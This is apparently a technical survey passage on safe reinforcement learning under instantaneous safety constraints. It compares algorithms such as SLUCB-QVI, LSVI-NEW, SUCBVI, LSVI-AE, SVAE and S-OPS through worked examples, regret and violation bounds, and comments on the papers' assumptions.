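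The mixture also has a reward bonus. Before any enlargement, this bonus is at least αu, because the learner estimates reward and cost from the same actions and uses the same β for both. Data that leave the cost of a feature direction uncertain also leave its reward uncertain. Multiply the bonus by κ. One part in κ covers the error in the estimated Q-value, and the rest, at least (κ − 1)αu, has to cover the loss from mixing. Since (1 − α)/α is at most 2u/Δ, it does so if

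κ = 1 + 2H/Δ

The mixture's score is then at least the true value of a⋆, so the learner is optimistic again. For a single step with rewards of at most 1, this is the factor 1 + 2/Δ from Pacchiano and colleagues.

For example, suppose an episode has ten steps, the limit is 0.5, and the safe action has a cost of 0.1. The margin is 0.4, so κ is 51. The best action has a cost of exactly 0.5 and a true Q-value of 6, while the safe action has a Q-value of 1. Assume that the learner's estimates are accurate but still uncertain, and that the ordinary reward bonus has its smallest possible value, αu.

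| | u = 0.10 | u = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic cost of the best action | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Largest permitted share of it | 0.80 | 0.976 |
| True value of the mixture | 5.00 | 5.88 |
| Score with the ordinary bonus | 5.08 | 5.89 |
| Score with 51 times the bonus | 9.08 | 6.38 |

Suppose there is also a third action, which the learner knows is worth about 5.5. With the ordinary bonus, the learner takes the third action because 5.5 is more than 5.08. If that action provides no data about the best one, the comparison never changes, and the learner loses 0.5 in every episode. With the larger bonus, the learner tries the mixture, which provides data about the best action's uncertain features. By the time u has fallen to 0.01, the mixture is actually better than the third action.

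In this example, the learner never certifies the best action, because that action's cost is exactly at the limit and adding any bonus pushes it over. The same case worsens Safe-LUCB's regret bound to order T^(2/3). Here, the only effect is that the share α approaches 1 without reaching it.

The proof then follows that of LSVI-UCB. Regret is at most (1 + κ) times the sum of the ordinary bonuses, plus a smaller term for random transitions. These bonuses are all for actions the learner took, so the elliptical potential lemma bounds their sum, and the algorithm needs no separate stage of random exploration.

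### The size of the bound

Amani and colleagues give a regret bound of order κ√(d³H³T), which is κ times the bound for LSVI-UCB. Its growth with the number of steps T nearly matches that of algorithms without a safety limit, as they say, but κ contains H/Δ. In terms of the number of episodes K, the bound is of order d^(3/2)H³√K/Δ. Here Δ is the smallest margin in any state at any step, so if the safe action in a single state has a cost of 0.46 instead of 0.1, κ rises from 51 to 501 in the example above, even if the learner hardly ever visits that state.

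If the learner doesn't know the costs of the safe actions, it has to repeat the safe action between 16 log K/Δ² and 64 log K/Δ² times to estimate the margin. With K = 10,000 episodes and a margin Δ of 0.4, that is roughly 900 to 3,700 times for each state and step. This is practical only if there are few states or many of them share the same estimate.

Amani and colleagues tested SLUCB-QVI on artificial problems with three steps, five features and 10,000 episodes, averaged over 20 runs. It never broke the limit. A version of LSVI-UCB that knew the true costs earned more reward, as expected. Another version, which didn't know the costs and maximised reward minus a weighted cost, broke the limit. A heavier weight reduced both its violations and its reward. The researchers treated β as a tuning parameter, so the results don't show how quickly SLUCB-QVI learns with the β that its proof requires.

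### Star convexity

The argument for the larger bonus depends on the learner being able to take the mixture, so Amani and colleagues require the features available in each state to be star-convex around those of the safe action. Every point on the straight line from the safe action's features to another available action's features must then belong to some available action. This condition is weaker than ordinary convexity, which requires the same for every pair of actions.

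They show the need for it with an example that has one state, one step and two actions. The first action, which is known to be safe, has features (1, 0), and the second has features (0, 1). The weights for both reward and cost are (0, 1), so the first action has a reward and cost of 0 and the second has a reward and cost of 1. Both are safe because the cost limit is 2. But if the learner can take only the first action until it has certified that the second is safe, all its data concern the first feature. It therefore learns nothing about the second action's cost and never takes that action. It earns 1 less than the best action in every episode, so its regret grows linearly.

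The example's numbers need correcting because the paper elsewhere assumes that costs are between 0 and 1. A learner that knew this would know that no action can exceed a limit of 2. The example still works with a limit of 0.5 and cost weights of (0, 0.4), which make the second action's cost 0.4. With two features, that action's bonus in SLUCB-QVI starts at 1.41 or more and never shrinks, so the action remains blocked. If mixtures of the two actions were also available, the learner could start with one whose features are about (0.65, 0.35). If the second action's bonus is 1.41, this mixture's pessimistic cost is just under 0.5, and each trial of it provides data about the second feature.

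Star convexity is plausible for quantities that can vary continuously, such as a dose or a power output, if the features change in proportion to the quantity, but not for a choice between overtaking and staying in lane, because there are no intermediate manoeuvres.

A learner can avoid the star convexity assumption by choosing at random, taking the best action with probability α and the safe one otherwise. Amani and colleagues' second algorithm, RSLUCB-QVI, does this and has a regret bound of the same order. Like the method of Pacchiano and colleagues, it limits only the expected cost of the random choice. In a test on Frozen Lake, a simulated grid with slippery ground, the cost of a move was the probability of entering a dangerous state, with a limit of 0.1. The algorithm did about as well as CISR, a method in which a teacher intervenes to keep the learner safe, with episodes of 1,000 steps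 instead of CISR's 10,000. But a learner that made seven moves in a row at the 0.1 limit would enter a dangerous state more than half the time.

*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) returns to a pure exploration phase for features that are not star-convex. Without star convexity, a small change in the estimated cost weights can greatly change which actions the learner permits, so the proof needs the extra data from this phase. The phase can't help in the two-action example, because the only action the learner may take provides no information about the other.

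### A safe action in every state

SLUCB-QVI also assumes that the learner knows a safe action in every state, which a later algorithm, LSVI-AE, does not require. Amani and colleagues consider the assumption realistic where a company's current strategy provides a cautious default. It is less realistic for a car going too fast into an icy bend, where no action may be safe any more.

The assumption rules out unsafe states. The learner will have a safe action in whatever state it reaches next, so it can permit any action whose own cost is within the limit. As Shi and colleagues point out, the learner can then estimate the safe actions at each step separately. For example, the permitted set at step 3 depends only on cost data from step 3, so uncertainty about costs at step 4 cannot block any action at step 3. If the best action in a state at step 4 is still uncertain, the learner can go to that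 state anyway, take a mixture there and collect the missing data.

If some states are unsafe, mixing actions no longer solves the problem, because it can bring an action's own cost under the limit but can't remove a possible next state. In a linear Markov decision process, the transition probabilities of a mixture of two actions are the weighted average of the two actions' transition probabilities. If one action leads to a dangerous state with probability 0.10, a mixture that gives it 80 per cent of the weight still leads there with probability at least 0.08.

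## 2023: how an uncertain later step rules out the best action now

Shi and colleagues dropped the assumption that every state has a safe action. In their setting, a state is unsafe if every action from it could lead to a next state that breaks the limit. The learner must never enter such a state.

### Two tests, from the last step backward

Before each episode, the learner works out an estimated safe set for every step. It starts from a pessimistic cost c̃ₕ(s,a,s′) for each transition, which is the estimated cost plus a confidence bonus. As in SLUCB-QVI, the known cost of the seed policy accounts for part of each estimate, and that part needs no bonus. The learner permits action a in state s at step h if the action passes two tests:

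Cost test: the largest c̃ₕ(s,a,s′) over all possible next states s′ is at most c̄.

Next-state test: every possible next state s′ is in the estimated safe set for step h+1.

A state belongs to the estimated safe set if at least one of its actions passes both tests. At the last step, H, the learner checks only the state's pessimistic cost, because no action follows. It uses the resulting set for the next-state test at step H−1 and works backward in this way to step 1.

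A state stays in the set if it has at least one action with no bad next states. Suppose every action has two possible next states and no two paths ever meet. In a six-step episode, a policy can reach 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 states after the first. If the learner can certify only 31 of the 32 final states, it can't use that policy. It can still take the policy's first action only if some state along the way has another action that avoids the uncertain state.

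Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, use nearly the same recursion to identify the states to avoid. They call a state potentially unsafe if every action in it can lead to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state at the next step. An always-safe policy exists exactly when the starting state is not potentially unsafe. But their learner, like Zuo and colleagues', treats actions as safe until it has evidence that they aren't, so it may break the limit while it learns.

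### Why the learner must know the possible next states

The next-state test requires a list of the possible next states for every action. Shi and colleagues assume that the learner starts with this list but doesn't know the probabilities. If an action's list leaves out an unsafe state, the learner may enter that state. If the list includes an unsafe state that the action can't lead to, the learner will never take the action, and its regret grows linearly if the best policy uses that action.

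Experience can't replace the list, because no amount of data can show that a probability is exactly zero. An action that has never led to a cliff in 1,000 trials could still have a 0.3 per cent chance of doing so, since a risk of that size produces no fall in 1,000 trials about 5 per cent of the time. If the limit forbids even the rarest violation, that remaining doubt would be enough to rule out the action. In a physical system, an engineer might get the list from known limits, such as those on speed and steering, but it has to be right for every state and action.

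### Why the tests guarantee safety

Shi and colleagues prove a safety theorem: with probability 1 − p, the learner stays within the limit at every step of every episode. They first show that the pessimistic costs are high enough, then work backward through the episode.

The first part is statistical. Let γ be the true cost weights and γ̂ the estimated ones, both without the part that the seed policy's known cost already covers. With probability 1 − p, the error satisfies

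√((γ − γ̂)ᵀΛ(γ − γ̂)) ≤ β₁, where β₁ = σ√(d log((2 + 2TD²/λ)/p)) + L√λ

Here σ is the scale of the noise in the cost measurements, and D and L bound the lengths of the features and the weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the estimated cost of a transition differs from the true cost by at most β₁√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ is the part of the transition's features perpendicular to those of the seed policy. The learner's bonus uses a β at least as large as β₁, so the pessimistic cost is never below the true cost. This holds for all episodes at once, so the risk of a violation does not accumulate across episodes.

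The rest follows by backward induction. At the last step, every state in the estimated safe set has a pessimistic cost of at most c̄, so its true cost is also within the limit. Suppose the learner can finish the episode safely from any state in the set for step h+1 by taking permitted actions. If it takes a permitted action at step h, the cost test ensures that the transition is within the limit whichever next state occurs. The next-state test ensures that this state is in the set for step h+1, from which the learner can finish safely by assumption. The same argument applies to each earlier step.

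The starting state must also be in the set, or the learner would have no permitted action. The seed policy provides such an action. In the paper, however, the learner knows the exact cost of only one seed transition per step. If the seed policy's transitions are random, the learner has to permit the other transitions because it knows the policy is safe, even if their pessimistic costs fail the cost test.

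### A six-step illustration

Shi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a diagram in which an episode has six steps, the learner has two actions, and one state at step 5 is unsafe. A policy that always takes action 1 can't reach the unsafe state, so its subgraph, G₁, is safe. A second policy takes action 2 at step 1 and action 1 at step 2. At step 3, it takes action 2 in the second state from the top and action 1 in the third. From step 4 on, it always takes action 2. Its subgraph, G₂, contains the unsafe state, so the learner must avoid this policy even if most episodes would not reach that state.

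The mistake in G₂ is in the third state at step 3. Action 1 is safe at that step, but the learner will then visit the unsafe state whatever it does at step 4. A learner that checked only the current step would permit the action. The backward tests first remove the unsafe state from the set for step 5. The state that always leads to it then has no permitted action, so the tests remove that state from the set for step 4, and action 1 fails the next-state test at step 3.

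The same tests can reject a safe action. Suppose G₁ is the best safe subgraph, and the learner is unsure whether the first two states at step 2 are safe. Action 1 then fails the next-state test at step 1, even though the learner knows the costs at step 1 exactly. Action 1 is a blocked action, meaning it is safe but lies outside the estimated safe set.

Neither more data about step 1 nor optimism about reward would help, because the learner compares only permitted actions. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue for a bonus on later uncertainty, but they don't work through it numerically.

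### A blocked action in numbers

This example is illustrative and does not come from the paper. An episode has three steps, and the cost limit is 0.5. At step 1, the learner picks a number a between 0 and 1, at a known cost of 0.1, and moves to a state xₐ. It has no further choices. It then goes to a harmless state with probability 99 per cent, or to a state yₐ, which has a cost of 0.1 + 0.3a, with probability 1 per cent.

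The learner knows the 0.1 but not the slope of 0.3. Its upper estimate of the slope is

0.3 + 1.7/√(1 + I)

where I is the sum of a² over all its visits to yₐ. A visit with a larger a provides more information because the slope then has a larger effect on the measured cost. At the start, I is 0 and the upper estimate is 2.0.

The learner knows the reward, which is 0.5 at a = 0, falls linearly to 0.4 at a = 0.2 and then rises linearly to 1 at a = 1. The table shows four of the options before the learner has any data.

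| a | Reward | True cost of yₐ | Pessimistic cost of yₐ | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.50 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 1.30 | no |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 2.10 | no |

Every option passes the cost test at step 1, where the cost is always 0.1. But yₐ is in the estimated safe set for step 3 only if a is at most 0.2. Since yₐ is a possible next state of xₐ, the same limit applies to xₐ at step 2. The learner can therefore choose only numbers up to 0.2 at step 1, which rules out the best action, a = 1, even though it is safe.

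A learner without a look-ahead bonus takes the permitted action with the highest reward, a = 0. In 1,000 episodes it visits y₀ about ten times and measures a cost of about 0.1 each time. These visits add nothing to I, because a² is 0, so the upper estimate of the slope stays at 2.0 and the learner plays a = 0 forever. It loses 0.5 in every episode, or 500 in 1,000 episodes. Ordinary optimism about value can't help, because the learner knows the reward and no reward comes after step 1.

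The learner could escape by visiting yₐ repeatedly. Each visit with a = 0.2 adds 0.04 to I. The first raises the largest permitted a only from 0.2 to about 0.203, but the learner can then use this larger a, which provides more information per visit. It can permit a = 1 once I reaches 288. A look-ahead bonus gives the learner a reason to start making these visits.

The dip in the reward keeps the learner at a = 0. If the reward rose steadily from there, the learner would choose a = 0.2 for the reward alone and collect the data as a side effect. Instead, to collect the data, it has to give up as much as 0.1 in reward per episode until it can permit an a above one third, where the reward exceeds 0.5 again.

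The probability of reaching yₐ does not affect which actions are blocked at the start. If it were one in a million instead of 1 per cent, the learner would still be limited to a ≤ 0.2. But it would visit yₐ only once in a million episodes on average, so the action would stay blocked for much longer. Under a limit on expected cost, by contrast, the learner could choose a = 1 in the first episode if the harmless state costs little, because at a probability of 1 per cent even a pessimistic cost of 2.10 adds only 0.021 to the expected cost at step 3.

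### When no safe action gives information

Now suppose the learner can choose only a = 0 or a = 1. The action a = 0 is permitted but gives no information about the slope, and a = 1 is not permitted until I reaches 288. Since I never rises above 0, a = 1 stays blocked. No bonus can change this, because a bonus only affects the ranking of permitted actions, and there is only one. The difficulty is the same as in the counterexample to learning without star convexity, except that here the uncertain cost comes two steps after the choice.

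A cleverer algorithm could not succeed either. In a second, dangerous environment, the slope is 0.6 and y₁ has a cost of 0.7, which is over the limit. While the learner plays a = 0, its data look the same there as in the original, safe environment, because y₀ has a cost of 0.1 in both. If the learner has at least a 95 per cent probability of never playing a = 1 in the dangerous environment, it must have the same probability of never playing it in the safe one. Its expected regret in the safe environment is therefore at least 0.95 × 500 = 475 after 1,000 episodes, and it grows linearly from there.

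Choosing randomly between the two actions doesn't help either. It would reduce the expected cost, which is how RSLUCB-QVI avoids needing star convexity, but any chance of playing a = 1 makes y₁ a possible state.

In an early grid-world experiment in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), moving east is safe if the learner can get back afterwards. One square on the way back has an unknown height, and one of its five possible heights would block the return, so the move is safe with probability 0.8. A learner that has to be certain of returning doesn't go east, although the exploration bonuses there are much higher. It does go if the required probability is lower.

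### Blocks that exploration can and cannot lift

The two versions of the constructed example differ in what the learner can learn from the permitted actions. Turchetta and colleagues define the largest set of states that any safe algorithm could certify in their setting, where transitions are known. They start from the seed set and repeat SafeMDP's tests until the set stops growing, assuming that the learner knows the safety of every state in the set to within ε. An action that leads outside the final set stays blocked, however the learner explores.

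A similar procedure works for the constructed example. Suppose the learner can determine the cost of any permitted yₐ to within 0.03. At a = 0.2, this leaves an error of up to 0.15 in the slope, so the upper estimate of the slope is 0.45 and the learner can permit every a up to 0.89. Measuring at a = 0.89 reduces the upper estimate to about 0.33, which is low enough to permit a = 1. Exploration can therefore remove this block. With only the two actions, even exact knowledge of y₀ leaves the slope unknown, so the procedure cannot permit any new action.

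If the learner could determine costs only to within 0.2, the same calculation would stop at a = 0.67, and the best action would stay blocked. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related effect for whole policies. The safe policies may form separate regions, and the learner can identify only the region connected to its initial safe set. The number of regions depends on how much the method tightens the safety limit as a precaution, and less tightening can join separate regions.

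A gap between the available actions does not always block the learner permanently, but getting past it can be extremely slow. Suppose the learner can choose any a up to 0.1, or a = 1, but nothing in between. Each visit to yₐ with a = 0.1 adds 0.01 to I, so the learner can permit a = 1 after 28,800 visits, or about 2.9 million episodes.

*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* relies on the same possibility in a setting where only actions can be unsafe. Its example is a car that can approach a junction slowly and let the traffic pass, or accelerate hard and merge first. Anything in between could cause a collision. The paper assumes that the learner can take every action in a region around a known safe one, and that the region is small enough for all of them to be safe whatever the cost weights are. Further away, there may be gaps between the available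 actions, but any action with a cost close to the limit must also be available in slightly weaker versions. Data from small variations of the slow approach can then help to show that the fast one is safe, but only if the same linear formula describes the cost of both.

A learner that can't extrapolate across a gap between safe policies may never find the ones on the other side. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) acknowledges that its method cannot discover safe policies separated from the known ones if reaching them would require trying policies that might be unsafe.

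A learner can sometimes cross such a gap if it can abandon a trial in time. *GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt, which tunes robot controllers starting from a known safe region and can miss safe regions separate from it. GoSafe first learns from which conditions a backup controller can still rescue the robot. It then tries policies that may be unsafe and switches to the backup controller if a trial becomes dangerous. This works only if there is still a safe way out when the danger becomes apparent. In the constructed example there is none, because the learner has no choice in x₁ and learns that it is going to y₁ only on arrival.

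These permanent blocks matter for regret because Shi and colleagues compare the learner with the best safe policy, including any the learner could never certify as safe. In the two-action version, that policy is a = 1, and no safe learner can have sublinear regret against it. A sublinear bound therefore requires an assumption that excludes such cases. Star convexity excludes this one because it requires the actions between a = 0 and a = 1 to be available.

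## Since 2023: regret bounds under other safety guarantees

LSVI-NEW, the algorithm of Shi and colleagues, stays within the limit with high probability, but its guarantees depend on a seed policy, a complete list of possible next states and star-convex features. Star convexity excludes the simplest model, in which each state-action pair has its own coordinate, because no action lies between two such pairs. Xiong and colleagues proved a regret bound in 2023 without any of these assumptions. Their learner may break the limit, but they bound the total violation.

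### States count as safe until the data show otherwise

Their model has S states and A actions, and the cost c(s) depends only on the state. If U is the set of states with a cost above the limit c̄, their recursion for potentially unsafe states starts from U at the last step and reads:

Uₕ = Uₕ₊₁ ∪ {s : every action in s has a possible next state in Uₕ₊₁}

The formula works if the possible next states are the same at every step. If they change over time, as the paper allows, the formula is too strict, and its first term should be U. Suppose the only bridge off an island closes at step 5, and a learner still there may drown. The island is a trap at step 5 but not at step 4, when the learner can still leave, yet the printed formula puts it in both sets.

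Before each episode, the learner runs this recursion with estimates that err on the side of calling states and actions safe. It takes the average measured cost of a state after n visits, subtracts √(2 log(SK/δ)/n), and counts the state as unsafe only if the result is above c̄. Its list of possible next states for each action starts empty, and the learner adds a state only after reaching it through that action.

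With high probability, the learner therefore never rules out a truly safe action, so the best safe policy is available from the first episode. The algorithm, SUCBVI, then runs value iteration over the permitted actions with an ordinary bonus for uncertain rewards and transitions. It stays optimistic without an enlarged bonus or a look-ahead bonus.

### Why early violations remove the block

In the earlier two-action example, the better action, a = 1, has a 1 per cent chance of leading to state y₁, where the cost is 0.4. Under a hard constraint, the learner cannot play this action because its upper estimate of the cost, 2.10, exceeds the limit of 0.5. An optimistic learner uses the lower estimate, 0.4 − 1.7 = −1.3, and plays a = 1 in the first episode. The lower estimate never rises above 0.4, so the action stays permitted and the learner has no regret.

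The drawback appears in the dangerous environment, where y₁ has a cost of 0.7. The learner plays a = 1 there too, and every visit to y₁ exceeds the limit by 0.2. If its estimates are accurate but uncertain, as before, it needs 72 visits, or about 7,200 episodes, before the lower estimate rises above 0.5. The total excess is then 14.4. If y₁ had a cost of 0.51 instead, the learner would need about 28,900 visits and the total excess would be 289, because a slight danger takes much longer to detect.

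An optimistic learner thus collects data that a hard constraint would prevent it from collecting. Its cost bonuses are for states it visits, and their sum grows only as the square root of the number of visits.

### How much violation and regret

Xiong and colleagues bound the total violation by order √(ST) + S²AH², where T = HK is the number of steps. The first term comes from states that the learner wrongly considers safe. The second comes from next states missing from its lists. Reaching a missing state can cause violations throughout an episode of H steps, but the learner then adds that state to a list, and the lists can hold at most S²AH entries in total. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a fixed gap, the first term becomes S divided by that gap, and the total stops growing with T, apart from logarithmic factors.

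The abstract gives regret of order √(H³SAT), but the theorem has H² in place of H³. The abstract is right. The algorithm keeps separate visit counts for each step, so there are SAH counts, but the proof sums them as if there were only SA. In terms of the number of episodes K, the bound is H²√(SAK).

A matching lower bound shows that the violations are unavoidable in this setting. Any learner with expected regret of at most HK/24 in every environment has expected violation of order √(ST) in at least one. The proof uses many final states, one of which is safe and gives no reward. The others give a reward of 1 per step but are slightly over the limit, except in some environments, where one of them is safe.

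Suppose 100 states give reward, each exceeds the safety limit by 0.05, and the learner spends 10,000 steps in them. That gives about 100 measurements per state. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.1, which is too large to detect an excess of 0.05. A learner that avoids all 100 states has linear regret in any environment where one of them is safe. If it keeps visiting them and none is safe, its total violation is 500. A learner that never breaks the limit can therefore have sublinear regret only under assumptions that exclude such environments, such as star convexity.

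Another lower bound shows that safety constraints can make reward harder to learn. In the example used to prove it, one unsafe action has a clearly higher reward than the rest, so a learner without constraints soon settles on it. A learner that must mostly avoid this action has to choose among safe options with nearly equal rewards, and its regret is of order √(HST).

Xiong and colleagues tested SUCBVI for 20,000 episodes on a 25-state grid, and its reward approached that of the best safe policy. A learner without constraints approached a higher reward by entering unsafe states, and three algorithms designed for budget constraints settled on policies with low expected cost. The costs were all 0 or 1 and the threshold was 0.5, so unsafe states were easy to recognise.

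### A penalty that grows with every episode

In 2024, Wei, Liu and Ying's *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* gave a similar guarantee for problems with very many states. It uses the linear Markov decision process of Jin and colleagues, with costs between −1 and 1 and a limit of 0. As with SLUCB-QVI, every state must have a safe action, so uncertainty about a later step can't block an action. But the learner doesn't need to know which action is safe, and the guarantee doesn't require star convexity.

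The algorithm, LSVI-AE, takes the action with the highest

Q(s,a) − Z · max(ĝ(s,a), 0)

Here Q is the optimistic value and ĝ is the estimated cost minus its confidence width. The weight Z is at least k after k episodes, and it also increases by the amount of any violation. Suppose one action has a Q-value of 6 and a ĝ of 0.05, and another has a Q-value of 4 and a ĝ below zero. The learner chooses the first while Z is below 40 and the second once Z exceeds 40. Early on, it will try actions that look unsafe if their Q-values are high enough. The weight never falls, whereas in the usual Lagrangian method it can fall after cautious steps, which lets them make up for dangerous ones.

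The best safe action has no penalty, since its ĝ is at most zero. Any action chosen over it can therefore have a penalty no larger than the possible difference in Q-values, which is of order H. Because Z is about k or more, the ĝ of the chosen action exceeds zero by at most order H/k in episode k. These excesses add up to at most 2H² log K, so most of the violation in the bound comes from the confidence widths.

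Wei and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(d³H⁴K), where d is the number of features. This is smaller than the SLUCB-QVI bound by a factor of H/Δ, which their comparison omits. Their lower bound of order Hd√(HK) shows that regret must grow with √K, but it is smaller than their upper bound by a factor of √(dH).

They state a violation bound of order H√(dK), which appears to be too small. The cost widths contain a factor of order √d. If a learner tries d unrelated actions equally often, the other factors sum to order √(dK) at each step, so the widths add up to order Hd√K over the whole run. The lower bound on violation is of order √(HK).

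The method also works when the cost has a known kernel, as in SafeMDP, instead of being linear in the features. The violation is then of order Hγ√K, where γ is the most information that K measurements can provide about the cost function. The bound is useful only if γ grows more slowly than √K. Rewards and transitions must still be linear.

In a test on a 10-by-10 Frozen Lake grid with 1,000 episodes of 15 steps, LSVI-AE earned about as much reward as a learner that ignored safety, with a much lower safety cost. A Lagrangian learner made little progress on reward, and the only learner it beat on safety cost was the one that ignored safety. Each state-action pair had its own feature coordinate, so the features were not star-convex.

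### When a bounded total is good enough

A bound on total excess treats 100 violations of 0.01 as equal to one violation of 1. This is reasonable when harm is roughly proportional to the excess and soon over, as when a server room runs a degree too warm or a delivery arrives late, but not for a drug overdose or a collision. These models also cap the cost of a step at 1 and assume that harm in one episode doesn't affect the start of the next. A bound of order √K still lets the total excess grow without limit as K increases.

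Training in a simulator is the clearest case where violations do no harm, but the policy that comes out of it must then be safe. A second algorithm by Xiong and colleagues, SRF-UCRL, addresses this. It explores without any reward and stops when every policy it still permits has an expected total excess of at most ε. To decide where to go, it calculates an uncertainty score for each action:

W(s,a) = M(s,a) + the average of the largest W over permitted actions in the next state

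The term M shrinks with the number of visits to the pair. Uncertainty at later steps raises the score of earlier actions, so W works much like a look-ahead bonus. But following W can lead SRF-UCRL into states of unknown safety, and its total violation during exploration is again of order √(ST) + S²AH². In a test with 11 states, the expected violation of its final policy fell to zero, while the expected violation of a version without safety constraints stayed above zero. The guarantee holds for the environment in which the learner trained, so it applies to the real environment only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

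### Easy and hard problems

Zuo and colleagues keep the optimistic approach but replace worst-case bounds with ones that depend on the problem. They let costs vary with the state, action and step, and require only that some always-safe policy exists. Their algorithm, SVAE, uses the observed variance of rewards and next-state values to set its reward bonus, so it explores less where outcomes vary little. It doesn't use observed variance for cost, because a rare high cost may be missing from the data so far, and the observed variance would then be zero.

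Its regret is of order

√(SAH · min{V, K·Var⋆}) + S√(AH³ · min{K, C}) + S²AH²

Var⋆ is the largest variance in total reward of any safe policy. V is the sum of the variance that the learner encounters in each episode before its first unsafe action. C measures how hard it is to recognise unsafe actions. An action that exceeds the limit by a gap g contributes 1/g². If an action is dangerous only because of where it can lead, it contributes the total for all actions in the dangerous next state, divided by the probability of reaching that state. If there are several such states, only the easiest one to identify counts.

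This makes the loss caused by uncertainty about a later step measurable. In one test, a tempting action led with probability p to a state where both actions exceeded the limit by 0.2. Each of those two actions contributes 25, so C is 50/p. As p fell from 0.40 to 0.05, C rose from 125 to 1,000, and the average number of times the learner took the tempting action rose from 117 to 932. The learner needed an average of 46.5 visits to the dangerous state at both values of p, but it had to wait longer for each visit when p was lower.

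Another test shows why the learner has to pass such findings backward. A high-reward branch led, after three transitions, to a state with no safe action. Once SVAE learned this, it never entered the branch again. A version that judged each action only by its own cost entered it about 9,910 more times in 10,000 episodes, and its total violation was 1,994, compared with 12 for SVAE.

The gain over SUCBVI depends on C. If C stays small while K grows, the leading term is at most √(SAH³K), which is smaller than the SUCBVI bound by a factor of √H. If Var⋆ is also zero, regret grows only like a power of log K. But when C is larger than K, the bound is S√(AH³K), which is worse than SUCBVI's if there are more states than steps. A lower bound shows that regret must depend on both reward variance and C, but its C term is smaller than the upper bound's by a factor of H√S.

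In a comparison on 5-by-5 grids, with 10,000 episodes of 20 steps, SVAE's violation was 7.7 per cent lower than SUCBVI's. Its regret was 45 per cent lower when the researchers counted only episodes that earned less than the best safe policy. By the usual definition, its regret was −2,406, because unsafe policies can earn more than the best safe one. Sublinear regret is therefore weak evidence of good learning unless violations are also low. SVAE's expected violation per episode fell from 0.38 in the first 500 episodes to 0.05 in the last 500, so it was still breaking the limit at the end.

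The theorems' guarantees don't apply to these runs because the researchers multiplied SVAE's reward bonus by 0.0003 and its cost width by 0.3. Even with full bonuses, the violation bounds would explain little about the results, because their S²AH² term would be 1,000,000, five times the number of steps in the experiment.

### Mixing with a safe policy

A learner can also escape the block if the limit applies to an expected total. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) studies problems where the losses to be minimised can change arbitrarily between episodes, while costs and transitions follow fixed but unknown distributions. "Hard" here means that the expected total cost must stay within a budget in every episode, not just on average over the run. The actual cost of an episode may still exceed the budget, so the regret bound is not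 directly comparable with those for limits at every step.

They analyse S-OPS, an algorithm from 2025 that starts with a known policy whose expected cost is below the budget. Before each episode, S-OPS chooses at random between this baseline and an exploring policy, and follows its choice to the end. If the budget is α, the baseline costs at most b and the exploring policy costs at most w > α, it picks the baseline with probability

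q = (w − α) / (w − b)

With a budget of 5, a baseline cost of 3 and an upper estimate of 8 for the exploring policy, the probability q of running the baseline is 0.6. The expected cost is then at most 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5. The learner can therefore run the exploring policy in 40 per cent of episodes and collect data before it knows whether that policy is within the budget. With a baseline cost of 4.9, this share would fall to about 3 per cent. An instantaneous hard constraint would rule out this mixing.

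The safety margin is Δ = α − b. For margins below 1, the original analysis gave regret of order √K/Δ², and Zuo and Stradi reduce this to √K/Δ without changing how the algorithm mixes policies. For a margin of 0.1, the factor falls from 100 to 10. The improvement comes from rearranging the mixing rule:

q = (1 − q)(w − α) / Δ

The original analysis summed the full excess w − α and accounted separately for how rarely the exploring policy might run, which introduced a second factor of 1/Δ. The new analysis keeps each excess weighted by 1 − q, the probability that the exploring policy runs. Running that policy produces the data that reduce its uncertainty, so the weighted excesses sum to order √K, and only one factor of 1/Δ remains.

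The same paper also introduces MA-OPS, which first searches for a safer baseline. The regret of MA-OPS is of order √K/ρ + 1/(Δρ), where ρ is the largest margin any policy can have, and a lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors. For a million episodes with Δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, ignoring other factors, the S-OPS bound is 100,000 and the MA-OPS bound is 11,000. The search again relies on random choices between whole policies, so it would not work under an instantaneous hard constraint either.

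The table compares the four main methods, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the last row, X counts each state separately at each step, and the regret shown is the leading term.

| Method | Main assumptions | Safety guarantee | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUCBVI | Finitely many states and actions; costs depend on the state; an always-safe policy exists | Bounded total excess over a limit at every step | H²√(SAK) | √(SHK) + S²AH² |
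| LSVI-AE | Linear Markov decision process; every state has a safe action, unknown to the learner | Bounded total excess over a limit at every step | H²√(d³K) | H√(dK) as stated; Hd√K by the calculation above |
| SVAE | Finitely many states and actions; an always-safe policy exists | Bounded total excess over a limit at every step | √(SAH · min{V, K·Var⋆}) + S√(AH³ · min{K, C}) + S²AH² | H√(SAK) + S²AH² |
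| S-OPS | Finitely many states and actions; a known policy with margin Δ | Expected total cost within budget in every episode, with high probability | H²X√(AK)/Δ | Zero for expected cost; single episodes may exceed the budget |

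## Since 2023: planning through an uncertain model, with experiments

The regret bounds in the previous section apply to problems with finitely many states or with known linear features. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, and its engineers rarely know features that describe its motion exactly. For such problems, researchers let the learner build a model of how its actions change the state and estimate how uncertain that model is. The learner can then simulate whole episodes before it acts and reject plans that might break the safety limit.

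### Stopping when no safe action is left

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simpler method, MASE, which checks only the state the learner has just reached. At each step h, the cost of an action must not exceed a limit bₕ, which may change during the episode and which the learner finds out only at that step. A budget for the whole episode can be expressed this way by setting bₕ to the amount that remains. If the budget is 20 and the learner has used 18, the limit for its next step is 2.

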